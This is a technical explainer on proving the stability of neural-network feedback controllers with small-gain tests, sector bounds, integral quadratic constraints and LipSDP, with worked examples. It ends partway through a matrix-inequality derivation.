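# Integral quadratic constraints and small-gain analysis of neural network feedback controllers

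## Feedback loops, stability, and the problem a neural controller poses

A feedback controller measures the state of a machine and uses it to compute the next command to the machine's motors, valves or rudder, usually many times a second. For most of the history of control engineering, the computation was a formula, often linear, that was simple enough to analyse by hand. Engineers now also train neural networks to do the job, by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) or by imitation of an existing controller, because a network can represent control laws that no linear formula can. They usually lose the proof that the machine will settle where it should. Small-gain analysis and integral quadratic constraints are two methods from control theory for recovering that proof. In both, the analyst replaces the network's exact equations with a few inequalities that its inputs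 and outputs satisfy, then proves stability for anything that satisfies them.

### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system under control, or its mathematical model, the plant. The simplest model in wide use is a linear time-invariant (LTI) system in discrete time:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

Here k counts time steps, x(k) is the state (for a pendulum, its angle and angular velocity), u(k) is the command, and A and B are fixed matrices. A state-feedback controller computes u(k) = π(x(k)) from the present state alone. If π is a neural network with one hidden layer, then

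u = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where the W's are weight matrices, the b's are constant offsets called biases, and φ applies a scalar activation function to each entry of its input. Common choices are tanh and the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v). Plant and controller together, each one's output feeding the other, form the closed loop.

An equilibrium is a state xₑ at which the closed loop stays if it starts there, so xₑ = A xₑ + B π(xₑ). It is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough to it remain close and converge to it. Its region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to xₑ. When that region is the whole state space, the stability is global.

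None of this follows from the behaviour of the parts. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, a handbook chapter, point out that a loop can be stable although neither component is, and unstable although both are. Two loops with a single state variable and a single neuron are enough to show the danger and the benefit. Take first

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) − tanh(3x(k)).

Without the controller the state halves at every step and dies away. The controller's output never leaves the interval from −1 to 1. Yet near zero the loop multiplies the state by 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 at each step, and from almost every start the state ends up jumping between about 0.64 and −0.64 for ever. Now take

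x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − tanh(x(k)).

This plant is unstable without control, but the controller stabilizes it near zero, where the loop multiplies the state by about 0.2 at each step. The controller's output never exceeds 1 in magnitude, while the plant's destabilizing effect grows with the magnitude of x. The two balance where 0.2x = tanh(x), just short of x = 5, and at the corresponding negative point. The region of attraction is the open interval between these two points. Trajectories that start at either endpoint stay there, and those that start farther out diverge.

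### Why simulation does not settle the matter

Simulating the loop from many starting states can be used to investigate stability, but Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) note in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that random simulation gives no formal guarantee. In the second example, every run starting between −4.9 and 4.9 would return. A run from 5.1 would fail, but its distance from the balance point grows by only a fifth at each step. After ten steps the state has reached only about 5.6, so a short simulation could easily be mistaken for a slow return. With one state variable, an engineer would find the boundary soon enough. With six, a grid of twenty values per variable needs 64 million runs and still leaves gaps between the grid points. Each run also uses one exact model of the plant, which the real machine will not match.

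A Lyapunov function gives one without any simulation. It is an energy-like function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every time step than before it. If such a function exists, the state has nowhere to go but the equilibrium. For the plant x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k) + x₂(k), x₂(k+1) = 0.5x₂(k), the function V = x₁² + 4x₂² will do:

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) = −0.75x₁² + x₁x₂ − 2x₂² < 0 for every nonzero state.

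The factor 4 matters. Plain squared length, x₁² + x₂², rises from 1 to 1.25 when the plant moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5), although the plant is stable. So the analyst has to search for a suitable function, and for linear systems the search has a convenient form. Write V(x) = xᵀPx with P a symmetric matrix. V is positive if P is positive definite, written P ≻ 0, meaning that xᵀPx > 0 for every nonzero x. V falls at every step if

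AᵀPA − P ≺ 0,

that is, if the matrix on the left is negative definite. The unknown P enters linearly, and a condition of this kind is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). A convex optimisation problem whose constraints are LMIs is a semidefinite program (SDP), and standard interior-point solvers handle SDPs of moderate size reliably. The matrix P that a solver returns is a certificate: anyone can check the two inequalities without repeating the search.

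This scheme fails when the loop contains a neural network, because the change in V is then no longer a quadratic function of the state. The analysis therefore requires a substitute for the network.

### One number for each component: the small-gain theorem

The crudest stand-in for the controller is a single number, its gain. We measure the size of a signal u by ‖u‖ = √(Σ|u(k)|²), the square root of its total energy. The gain γ of a system with input u and output y is the largest ratio ‖y‖/‖u‖ over all inputs. For a stable LTI system, the gain equals the peak of the frequency response. For a controller without memory, such as u = −tanh(cx), it is at most the steepness of the steepest line from the origin to the graph, which is c here.

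George Zames, then at MIT, set out a stability theory in these terms in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (1966). The aim was to derive conditions on the separate components under which the closed loop keeps its signals bounded, without assuming at the outset that anything is linear or constant in time. The result now known as the small-gain theorem says that if both components have finite gain and

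γ₁γ₂ < 1,

then the feedback loop also has finite gain, provided that the loop equations have a solution in the first place. In plain words, a disturbance that comes back weaker after each trip round the loop cannot build up. The algebra is as short as the idea. Let e₁ and e₂ be the signals entering the two components and d₁ and d₂ the outside disturbances. Then ‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖e₂‖ and ‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖d₂‖ + γ₁‖e₁‖, and substituting the second into the first gives

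‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖d₂‖) / (1 − γ₁γ₂).

The small-gain theorem needs almost no information about the loop, so its conclusions are weak. For example, the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) has a gain of 2 from u to x. With the controller u = −tanh(cx), the small-gain condition is 2c < 1, which certifies stability for c below 0.5, but the loop is globally stable for every c up to 1.5. The certified range is three times too small because a controller and its negative have the same gain, so the theorem must also cover u = +tanh(cx), which makes the equilibrium at zero unstable once c exceeds 0.5. *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2020) applies the condition to neural controllers and calls it "highly conservative". It also notes that the condition cannot be used for a plant without finite gain, which excludes every plant that is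 unstable without a controller.

### The Lur'e problem

An older problem uses more information about the nonlinear component. In the 1940s the Soviet engineer Anatoly Lur'e studied a linear system in feedback with one nonlinear component, such as a valve whose response is not quite proportional to its input. The exact response curve was unknown, but it lay between two straight lines. The Lur'e problem is to decide whether the loop is stable for every curve between those lines. Control theorists call this property absolute stability, and they spent much of the 1960s and 1970s developing tests for it. *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems. II* (1966), the second part of Zames's paper, gives stability conditions for this configuration in terms of circles in the frequency plane.

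The condition on the curve is a sector bound. A function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0 for all v,

which holds exactly when the graph runs between the lines through the origin with slopes α and β. Both tanh and ReLU lie in the sector [0, 1]. A slope restriction is stronger. It requires the slope of the chord between any two points of the graph, and not only between the origin and another point, to lie between α and β. A curve in the sector [0, 1] may jump or wiggle steeply as long as it stays between its lines. A curve with slopes restricted to [0, 1] may not. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, observe that the activation functions in common use are gradients of convex functions, and that slope restrictions follow from this. The logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), shows why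 the distinction has practical weight: it satisfies a slope restriction, but it equals 0.5 at v = 0, so it has no sector bound with finite slopes about the origin. The remedy is to measure input and output from their equilibrium values. A slope restriction then yields a sector bound about the equilibrium, wherever that is, and this also takes care of the biases.

A neural controller fits Lur'e's scheme once the analyst separates its linear operations from its activations. Let v be the input to the hidden layer and w its output. With the equilibrium at zero and the biases left out, the loop with a one-layer network becomes

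x(k+1) = A x(k) + B W₂ w(k),  v(k) = W₁ x(k),  w(k) = φ(v(k)).

The first two equations are an LTI system with input w and output v, and the third is the nonlinear component. For a deeper network, we stack the inputs of all the layers into a single vector v and all their outputs into w, and the weights between layers become further linear connections from w to v. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) point out in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* that a neural network is a set of linear connections closed through an activation function, just as a discrete-time linear state-space model is a set closed through a delay.

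A neural controller differs from Lur'e's valve in two ways. It may contain hundreds of nonlinear components instead of one, and engineers know the exact shape of each, such as tanh. A proof for every curve in the sector must cover a vast family of controllers, only one of which is the real one. The loop may well be stable with the real controller even if another member of the family would make it unstable. This causes the conservatism in all these methods, which is the gap between what is true of a loop and what the test can prove.

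### From a sector bound to a proof

A sector bound is useful because it is quadratic, like the Lyapunov function. Go back to x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − w(k) with w = tanh(cx), and try V = x². The sector bound says that w(cx − w) ≥ 0. Take the change in V and add 4/3 times this nonnegative quantity:

(0.5x − w)² − x² + (4/3) w(cx − w) = −0.75x² + (4c/3 − 1) xw − w²/3.

If w is treated as a free variable, the right-hand side is negative for all x and w that are not both zero exactly when 0 < c < 1.5. The added term is never negative, so the change in V is then negative too. This proof covers the whole range in which the loop is stable, while the small-gain theorem covered a third of it, and the improvement comes entirely from keeping track of the sign.

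The number 4/3 is a multiplier, a free weight that selects one valid quadratic constraint from a family. Adding weighted constraints to the inequality one wants to prove is called the S-procedure, a standard tool of robust control (the branch of control theory that deals with imperfectly known plants). With many neurons, each neuron has its own weight. The matrix inequality is linear in P and the weights, so an SDP solver can search for all of them at once.

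The second example, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh(x(k)), needs a sector that holds only on an interval. No test based on the sector [0, 1] can prove stability, because that sector contains the zero function, and with zero control the state grows without bound. For nonzero states between −4 and 4, however, tanh(x)/x lies between tanh(4)/4 ≈ 0.25 and 1, so each step multiplies the state by a factor between 0.2 and about 0.95. V = x² therefore decreases and the state never leaves the interval, which makes the interval part of the region of attraction. Yin and colleagues base their theorem for multi-layer networks on local sectors of this kind.

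### Integral quadratic constraints

A sector bound holds separately at each instant, but many useful facts about a component do not have that form. For example, a delay returns exactly the energy it receives, but later, so describing this property requires comparing whole signals. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is a quadratic inequality on a component's input v and output w that holds when summed or integrated over all time, possibly after both signals have passed through a linear filter. *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Megretski and Rantzer, 1995) describes it as a virtual experiment in which the component receives a test signal of finite energy, and its input and output then pass through a stable filter with two outputs. The component satisfies the IQC if, for every such test signal, the filter's second output has at least as much energy as its first.

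In frequency terms, let q(ω) stack the Fourier transforms of v and w. The IQC defined by a matrix function Π is then

∫ q(ω)ᴴ Π(ω) q(ω) dω ≥ 0,

where the superscript H denotes the conjugate transpose. The journal version of the work, Megretski and Rantzer's paper of the same title (1997), appeared in the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*. The idea itself was older. Megretski and Rantzer credit Vladimir Yakubovich, who used and named such constraints in the 1970s, while a project page at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, KTH's *Integral quadratic constraints*, puts their introduction in the 1960s. What the two authors added was a stability theorem with mild conditions and a route to computation.

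Their theorem concerns a stable LTI system G in feedback with a troublesome component Δ of finite gain. The loop is stable if, for some ε > 0, the stacked matrix [G; I] satisfies

[G; I]ᴴ Π [G; I] ≤ −εI at every frequency,

provided that the loop equations remain solvable, and the IQC remains true, when Δ is scaled down by any factor τ between 0 and 1. The scaling carries the proof. At τ = 0 there is no feedback and the loop is trivially stable. The frequency inequality yields one bound on the loop's response that is the same for every τ, so stability at one value of τ implies stability a fixed distance further on, and finitely many such steps reach τ = 1. The small-gain theorem is a special case. Choose Π with I and −I on its diagonal: the IQC then says that the gain of Δ is at most 1, and the frequency inequality says that the gain of G is less than 1.

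A component usually satisfies several IQCs, and it also satisfies any sum of them with nonnegative weights. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma makes the condition over infinitely many frequencies equivalent to a single LMI in those weights and one extra matrix, so choosing the multipliers is again an SDP.

An example in the 1995 report shows how much the choice of constraints matters. The plant has three state variables, and its command passes through a saturation, a function equal to its input between −1 and 1 and constant beyond. The question is how large the feedback gain k can be without losing stability. The small-gain theorem allows k up to about 1.37, with or without an unknown delay in the loop. The other tests assume no delay. The circle criterion, which uses only the sector bound, allows 8.12. The Popov criterion, which adds one family of constraints, allows 8.90. The Zames-Falb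 constraints, which use the fact that saturation is increasing and odd, prove stability for every positive k.

Megretski and Rantzer remark that if no weighted combination of the listed IQCs passes the test, then some bounded component satisfies all of them and destabilises the loop. A failed test therefore suggests that the IQCs describe the actual component too loosely and that more constraints are needed. It is not evidence that the actual component destabilises the loop.

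### Neural networks before 2019

Control theorists applied these methods to neural networks well before deep learning. In *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks*, Suykens and Vandewalle (1995) treated recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back into their own inputs, as "NLq systems", which alternate linear operators with static nonlinear operators that satisfy a sector condition. With Bart De Moor, they extended the theory to control. Their book chapter *NLq Theory* (1996) covers neural controllers connected to neural models of the plant, and their journal article *NLq theory* (1997) covers both checking a network's stability and imposing it.

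A group at Colorado State University studied the harder case of a network that is still learning. In *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (2000), Kretchmar notes that a controller learning by trial and error on real helicopters might crash thousands of them before finding a stable control law. The dissertation therefore treats the network's tanh activation and the change in its weights during training as uncertainty in an otherwise linear loop. A sector bound covers the activation, and a permitted range around the current weights covers their change. The learning algorithm alternates between a stability phase, which computes how far the weights may move while the loop remains provably stable, and a learning phase, which trains the network within those limits. Kretchmar ran the stability check with both IQCs and μ-analysis, a related tool from robust control, on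 tasks that included a simulated distillation column and laboratory heating equipment. Kretchmar, Young and colleagues published the journal version as *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (2001). The same group extended the IQC analysis to recurrent networks in Anderson, Young and colleagues' *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2007).

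In 2018 Kim, Patrón and Braatz published a standard representation for dynamic neural network models that separates the linear part from the activations, and they tested global stability with quadratic constraints and Lyapunov functions. Yin and colleagues later adopted this separation.

### What changed around 2019

By then neural networks had become much larger, and people outside control theory wanted guarantees about them. Image classifiers changed their answers after imperceptible changes to the input, and reinforcement learning with deep networks had revived interest in neural controllers. Fazlyab and colleagues brought the quadratic constraints of robust control to this setting. Their problem had no plant and no time in it: given a set of possible inputs to a feedforward network, show that every output lies in a safe set. They removed the activation functions, kept quadratic constraints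 on the values before and after each activation, and reduced the question to one matrix inequality,

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ allows zero as well as negative values. The first matrix encodes the input set, the second the activations together with the network's weights, and the third the safety requirement. Multiply the inequality on both sides by the vector of actual signals in the network. The first two terms are then nonnegative, so the third cannot be positive, and that is the safety property. P and Q are unknowns that the solver chooses, while S is given.

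The mathematics was mostly familiar, and the view of a network as linear maps alternating with sector-bounded functions goes back to Suykens and Vandewalle, but the new framework was broader in scope. It covered deep feedforward networks with any of the usual activation functions, including ReLU, and allowed constraints that couple neurons in different layers. Analysts could include or omit whole classes of constraints to trade accuracy against computing time. Fazlyab and colleagues also listed other uses for the same description, including analyzing closed-loop stability and bounding a network's Lipschitz constant. Yin and colleagues took up closed-loop stability in 2020 by adding an LTI plant and a Lyapunov function. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, and a bound on it can serve as the network's gain in the small-gain theorem.

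## The small-gain test: bounding the whole network by one number

An upper bound L on a network's Lipschitz constant can stand in for its gain if the network π satisfies π(0) = 0. Then ‖π(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖ at every state, and summing squares over time shows that the gain is at most L. Standard software computes the plant's gain γ, and the small-gain test becomes

γL < 1.

Takase and colleagues applied the small-gain test to a linearised model of the pitching motion of NASA's Generic Transport Model, a small free-flying replica of a twin-jet airliner. The plant's gain is 30.8, so L must be below about 0.032. They rescaled each of their network's three weight matrices to a spectral norm of 0.31 (a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can lengthen a vector, as a factor). The product 30.8 × 0.31³ is about 0.92, which is below 1, so the loop passes. An ordinary network trained for the same task had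 spectral norms of 9.6, 9.4 and 2.4, whose product is nearly 6,700 times the limit. The rescaled network was provably safe, but it controlled the aircraft poorly.

Designers can also use the stability margin to lower gains elsewhere in the loop. In *Neural-ESO* (2026), a network shares the loop with a controller and an observer (a component that estimates what the sensors do not measure). The small-gain inequalities contain the network's Lipschitz constant, and a smaller constant lowers the gains that the controller and observer need for stability. The proof shows that the errors end up within a fixed bound, which is weaker than convergence to zero.

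### Unstable plants need a linear part first

Consider the plant

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k).

After a single nudge, the state grows by 10% at every step, so the plant has no finite gain and the small-gain test does not apply. Takase and colleagues had to exclude their inverted pendulum for this reason.

The way round this is to move a linear part of the controller into the plant. Write u = −0.6x + r(x), where r is the residual, the part of the controller that the linear term does not account for. The loop becomes

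x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + r(x(k)).

The remaining linear system is the stable plant from the earlier small-gain example, which has a gain of 2. The test therefore requires that r(0) = 0 and that r have a Lipschitz constant below 0.5.

The same result follows from a Lyapunov function. Take V = 2x² and add the nonnegative quantity x² − r²/L² to its change over one step:

2(0.5x + r)² − 2x² + x² − r²/L² = −0.5x² + 2xr + (2 − 1/L²)r².

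The right-hand side is negative for all x and r that are not both zero exactly when L < 0.5. For a plant with several state variables, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, write this argument as a single LMI. With L as the Lipschitz bound, it asks for a matrix P ≻ 0 such that

[ AᵀPA − P + I,  AᵀPB ;  BᵀPA,  BᵀPB − I/L² ] ≺ 0,

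where the semicolon separates the rows and A already includes the linear part of the controller. The network's weights appear only through L, so adding layers does not enlarge the LMI.

The condition r(0) = 0 puts the equilibrium at zero but is not needed for convergence. If the network's biases give r(0) = c, each step still multiplies the distance between any two trajectories by at most 0.5 + L, so all trajectories converge to one equilibrium within |c|/(0.5 − L) of zero.

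Any linear gain K between −2.1 and −0.1 stabilizes the plant and could replace −0.6, but the choice affects what the test can prove. With K = −0.6, the test certifies every controller whose slope stays strictly between −1.1 and −0.1. With K = −1.1, the linear loop is x(k+1) = r(x(k)), its gain is 1, and the certified slopes run from −2.1 to −0.1, the whole range in which a linear controller would stabilize the plant. With more state variables, usually no choice of K makes the test exact.

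When the controller is an already trained network, the analyst has to extract K from it. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) suggests using the network's derivative at the equilibrium as K. If that derivative does not exist or does not stabilize the plant, the paper instead averages linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output over some region.

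The output of a saturating network such as a tanh network is bounded, so far from the origin the residual π(x) + 0.6x behaves like 0.6x, and its Lipschitz constant is at least 0.6. The test therefore fails, and it fails for every other K too, because a bounded command cannot hold an unstable plant at every state, as the 1.2x example showed. For an unstable plant, a global small-gain proof is realistic only if the designer adds the network to a linear law that remains active at all states, as Wang, Seiler and colleagues do in their spacecraft docking example. If the network is the only controller, the proof has to be local.

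### Multiplying the layers' norms

The simplest bound on L follows two different inputs through the network. The first weight matrix lengthens the difference between them by at most its spectral norm, and the biases cancel. An activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 cannot lengthen the difference further. Repeating the argument layer by layer gives

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖

for a network with m weight matrices. This costs almost nothing to compute. It is also usually far too large, because the network attains it only if the direction that one layer stretches most comes out as the direction that the next layer stretches most, all the way through.

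A network with two hidden neurons shows the loss. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, use one equivalent to

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which closely follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. In the 1.1x example, that would more than halve the factor by which a designer may scale the network. In a deep network the excess can multiply from layer to layer.

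### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the product with a semidefinite program called LipSDP. Take the one-hidden-layer network u = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ and two inputs that differ by δx. Let δv = W₁δx be the resulting difference before the activations, δw the difference after them, and δu = W₂δw the difference in the output. If the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1, every neuron i satisfies

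δwᵢ(δvᵢ − δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP looks for a nonnegative weight tᵢ for each neuron, collected in a diagonal matrix T, and for the smallest number ρ such that

[ −ρI,  W₁ᵀT ;  TW₁,  −2T + W₂ᵀW₂ ] ⪯ 0.

Multiplying this inequality on both sides by the vector (δx, δw) gives

‖δu‖² − ρ‖δx‖² + 2 Σ tᵢδwᵢ(δvᵢ − δwᵢ) ≤ 0.

The sum is nonnegative, so ‖δu‖ ≤ √ρ ‖δx‖, and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound.

LipSDP is tighter partly because it uses the direction of each neuron's response. The product bound assumes only that an activation's output changes by no more than its input. LipSDP also uses the slope restriction, under which the output cannot fall when the input rises. In the cosine network, both neurons receive the same input change δx and each output changes by an amount between 0 and δx, so the difference between their outputs changes by at most |δx|. LipSDP gives this bound, √ρ = 1, with T equal to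 the identity. The product bound is 2 because it also allows the impossible case in which one neuron's output rises by δx while the other's falls by δx.

The separate weights also help when neurons have very different scales. The function 0.1 tanh(10x₁) + 10 tanh(0.1x₂) has a Lipschitz constant of √2. The product of its layers' norms is about 100, because it combines the first neuron's input weight of 10 with the second neuron's output weight of 10. Suitable weights in T reduce the LipSDP bound to exactly √2.

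For deeper networks, the matrix gains a block for every layer. In tests on five-hidden-layer networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, Fazlyab and colleagues obtained tighter bounds with one weight per neuron than with either of two competing methods. For a single hidden layer, this version took about 5 seconds with 500 neurons but 12 minutes with 3,000. Splitting a network into groups of layers and multiplying their bounds saves time but brings back some of the product bound's looseness. Newer algorithms approximate LipSDP much faster, although *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on it as much less scalable than the norm product.

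Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version of LipSDP with extra weights that couple pairs of neurons. They presented it as their most accurate variant, but it is wrong. Pauli and colleagues disproved it with the cosine network, for which the coupled version allows an arbitrarily small ρ. The two neurons have the same input weight, so δv₁ = δv₂, and the coupling constraint then forces δw₁ = δw₂. But δw₁ and δw₂ can differ, because the biases place the neurons at different points of the tanh curve, which can be steep at one and nearly flat at the other. The corrected theorem allows only a diagonal T. The comparison on handwritten digits used diagonal weights, so it is unaffected. Fazlyab and colleagues also remarked that their tightest version almost reaches a lower bound on the true constant, but this is no longer evidence of accuracy.

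### Local constants and disturbances that never stop

A saturating controller can pass a small-gain test over a limited range of states, provided that the analyst also proves that the state stays in that range. Wang, Weng and Daniel set up such a test for a disturbance that continues for ever but never exceeds a size w̄. Its total energy may be infinite, so they measure each signal by its peak. The gain of a single-input, single-output linear system is then the sum of the absolute values of its impulse response. When the plant model is exact, their two conditions for a loop that starts at rest are

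γL < 1 and γ_w w̄ / (1 − γL) ≤ ȳ,

where γ and γ_w are the peak gains to the measurement from the controller's output and from the disturbance, and L bounds the controller's gain for measurements up to ȳ. The first condition bounds the measurement. The second ensures that it never leaves the range in which L is valid.

Take the unstable plant again, with a saturating controller and a disturbance:

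x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) − tanh(0.6x(k)) + w(k).

With K = −0.6, the residual is r(x) = 0.6x − tanh(0.6x), and both peak gains are 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. For |x| ≤ 2.5, the residual is at most 0.238|x|, so the first product is 0.476 and the second condition holds for disturbances up to 0.655. A wider range makes the residual larger relative to x, while a narrower one leaves less room for the disturbance. The limit of 0.655 is nearly exact, since a constant disturbance of 0.66 makes the state diverge. This result depends on L bounding the ratio |r(x)|/|x|. The steepest slope of r over the same range is about 0.49, and using slopes instead of ratios lowers the best certified disturbance to about 0.33.

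The test performed much worse on a trained network. Wang, Weng and Daniel used a cart-pole, a cart that must keep a hinged pole upright, and disturbed the measurement of the pole's angle. With local Lipschitz constants, the largest disturbance that met the conditions was 0.014 degrees. This figure is not a true certificate, because they estimated the constants by sampling. Sampling can miss the steepest point, so the comparison favors the small-gain test.

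Their own method bounds the range of the network's output directly and checks that a box of signal values maps into itself. They prove that it succeeds whenever the small-gain conditions hold. With the pole allowed to deviate by 0.7 degrees, it certified a disturbance 5.3 times larger. It guarantees that signals stay bounded, but not that the loop settles when the disturbance ends.

### Sign, timing and direction

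Even an exact Lipschitz constant leaves out much of what determines stability. The first tanh example showed that it omits the sign of the feedback. The loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + sx(k) is stable for s between −1.5 and 0.5, but the test accepts only −0.5 to 0.5. The gap arises because the linear system's gain depends on frequency. The system doubles a constant signal, and positive feedback reinforces constant signals, so instability begins at s = 0.5. Negative feedback reinforces a signal that alternates in sign at every step. The linear system shrinks such a signal to two thirds of its size, so instability begins only at s = −1.5. The small-gain test uses the larger gain of 2 for both signs of feedback, so it rejects the stable loops with s between −1.5 and −0.5.

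*Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) describes the small-gain theorem geometrically for linear systems. The theorem confines the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes one trip round the loop to a disc centred at zero, with the matrix's norm as radius, and then bounds that norm by the product of the components' norms. Because the disc extends equally in every direction, the test cannot distinguish a signal that returns in step from one that returns inverted or late.

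Sometimes that is an advantage. If the command arrives one step late, then x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + s x(k−1), and the stable range shrinks to −1 < s < 0.5. As the delay grows, the lower end of the range approaches −0.5. The small-gain test certifies exactly the interval that is stable for every delay. This guarantee is useful when the delay is unknown, but when there is known to be no delay, the test excludes two thirds of the stable negative values of s.

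When a bound on a component's gain is all that is known about it, no test can improve on the small-gain condition. *Phase Analysis of MIMO LTI Systems* (2019) recalls that the condition is also necessary, in the sense that if it fails for a linear plant, some component within the gain bound destabilizes the loop. The same work develops a counterpart for linear systems that limits the components' phases, or how far they shift a signal in time relative to its period. *Phase of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) extends the idea to nonlinear components. However, much more is known about a neural controller than its gain or phase.

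Direction matters once there are several state variables. Consider

x₁(k+1) = 0.9x₁(k) + u(k),  x₂(k+1) = 0.1x₂(k),  u = 5 tanh(x₂).

There is no feedback in this example, because the network responds only to x₂ and its commands affect only x₁. The second state, x₂, decays by itself, so the command decays, and then x₁ does too. But the small-gain test cannot establish this stability, because the plant's gain of 10 times the network's Lipschitz constant of 5 is 50, and the test requires a product below 1. The two gains leave out which state the plant amplifies commands into and which state the network responds to.

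Wang, Seiler and colleagues use a more general test, which describes the network by a quadratic form in its input and output, including terms that multiply the two together. The small-gain test sets these cross terms to zero and weights all inputs equally and all outputs equally. The sector proof for tanh used a cross term to distinguish positive from negative feedback. In the docking example, the best small-gain bound on how strongly thrust disturbances affect the spacecraft's motion is 1.79, compared with 1.15 for a test that keeps the network's layers.

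### A separate bound for each partial derivative

In a network with several inputs and outputs, each partial derivative ∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ gives the response of command πᵢ to state variable xⱼ. Jin and Lavaei's *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning: A Control-Theoretic Perspective* (2018) bounds each derivative separately. According to Yin and colleagues, the method builds quadratic constraints from these bounds. Takase and colleagues describe the resulting test as a semidefinite feasibility problem.

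The constraints follow from calculus. Suppose that π(0) = 0 and that ∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ always lies between aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ. Averaging the derivatives along the straight line from 0 to x gives

πᵢ(x) = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ, with qᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼxⱼ and aᵢⱼ ≤ sᵢⱼ ≤ bᵢⱼ.

Each piece then satisfies its own sector bound,

(qᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼxⱼ)(bᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0,

and can have its own multiplier in an LMI. The lower and upper bounds need not be symmetric about zero, so the sign survives. In the 1.1x example, with K = −0.6, this proves stability for residual slopes anywhere strictly between −1.5 and 0.5. Direction survives as well. In the two-state example, the derivative with respect to x₁ is zero and the one with respect to x₂ lies between 0 and 5. The function V = x₁² + 200x₂² falls at every step for all responses within those bounds.

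The number of constraints depends on how many inputs and outputs the controller has, not how many neurons it has. The docking network has four inputs, two outputs and 514 neurons, and would need only eight constraints. The analyst must still establish the derivative bounds, and loose bounds weaken the result just as a loose Lipschitz constant does. Wang, Weng and Daniel point out that the method also assumes disturbances of finite energy and requires a Lipschitz-continuous controller, which excludes one that switches between discrete commands.

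Separate bounds on the derivatives also lose the relations between them. For u = tanh(x₁ − x₂), the two partial derivatives are always equal and opposite, so the controller responds only to the difference between the states. Bounding one derivative between 0 and 1 and the other between −1 and 0 also allows a controller that responds fully to x₁ and ignores x₂. A constraint on the tanh neuron itself, whose input is x₁ − x₂, rules that controller out.

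## Bounding each neuron: sector constraints and the matrix inequality test

Yin and colleagues put a separate constraint on each neuron. Their first theorem, which appeared in 2020 and then in the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2022, covers a feedforward network that controls an LTI plant. It gives matrix inequalities whose unknowns are a Lyapunov matrix P and one weight per neuron. If a solver finds values that satisfy them, the loop is stable, and P defines an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop converges. A second theorem covers uncertain plants.

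### From the network to a matrix inequality

As before, v stacks the inputs of all the activation functions and w their outputs. At an equilibrium x, u, v and w have constant values, and δx, δu, δv and δw denote the deviations from those values. The biases cancel in the deviations, which leaves linear relations:

δu = N₁δw,  δv = N₂δx + N₃δw.

For a network with two hidden layers and weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, these matrices are

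N₁ = [0, W₃],  N₂ = [W₁ ; 0],  N₃ = [0, 0 ; W₂, 0].

The activations themselves enter only through sector bounds about the equilibrium. If neuron i has the sector [αᵢ, βᵢ], then for any weight λᵢ ≥ 0

2λᵢ(δwᵢ − αᵢδvᵢ)(βᵢδvᵢ − δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

Now take V = δxᵀPδx, compute its change over one time step, and add the constraints of all the neurons. The theorem asks for the total to be negative:

V(k+1) − V(k) + 2 Σ λᵢ(δwᵢ − αᵢδvᵢ)(βᵢδvᵢ − δwᵢ) < 0

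for every δx and δw that are not both zero. Here δw is a free variable, no longer tied to δv by the activation function. After substitution of the linear relations, the left-hand side is a quadratic form in δx and δw, so the condition says that one symmetric matrix is negative definite. In notation close to that of Calafiore and El Ghaoui, let F = [A, BN₁] be the matrix that takes (δx, δw) to the next δx, and let Z = [N₂, N₃] be the one that takes it to δv. With X = [I, 0] and H = [0, I] to pick out δx and δw, the inequality is

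FᵀPF − XᵀPX + (H − D_αZ)ᵀΛ(D_βZ − H) + (D_βZ − H)ᵀΛ(H − D_αZ) ≺ 0,

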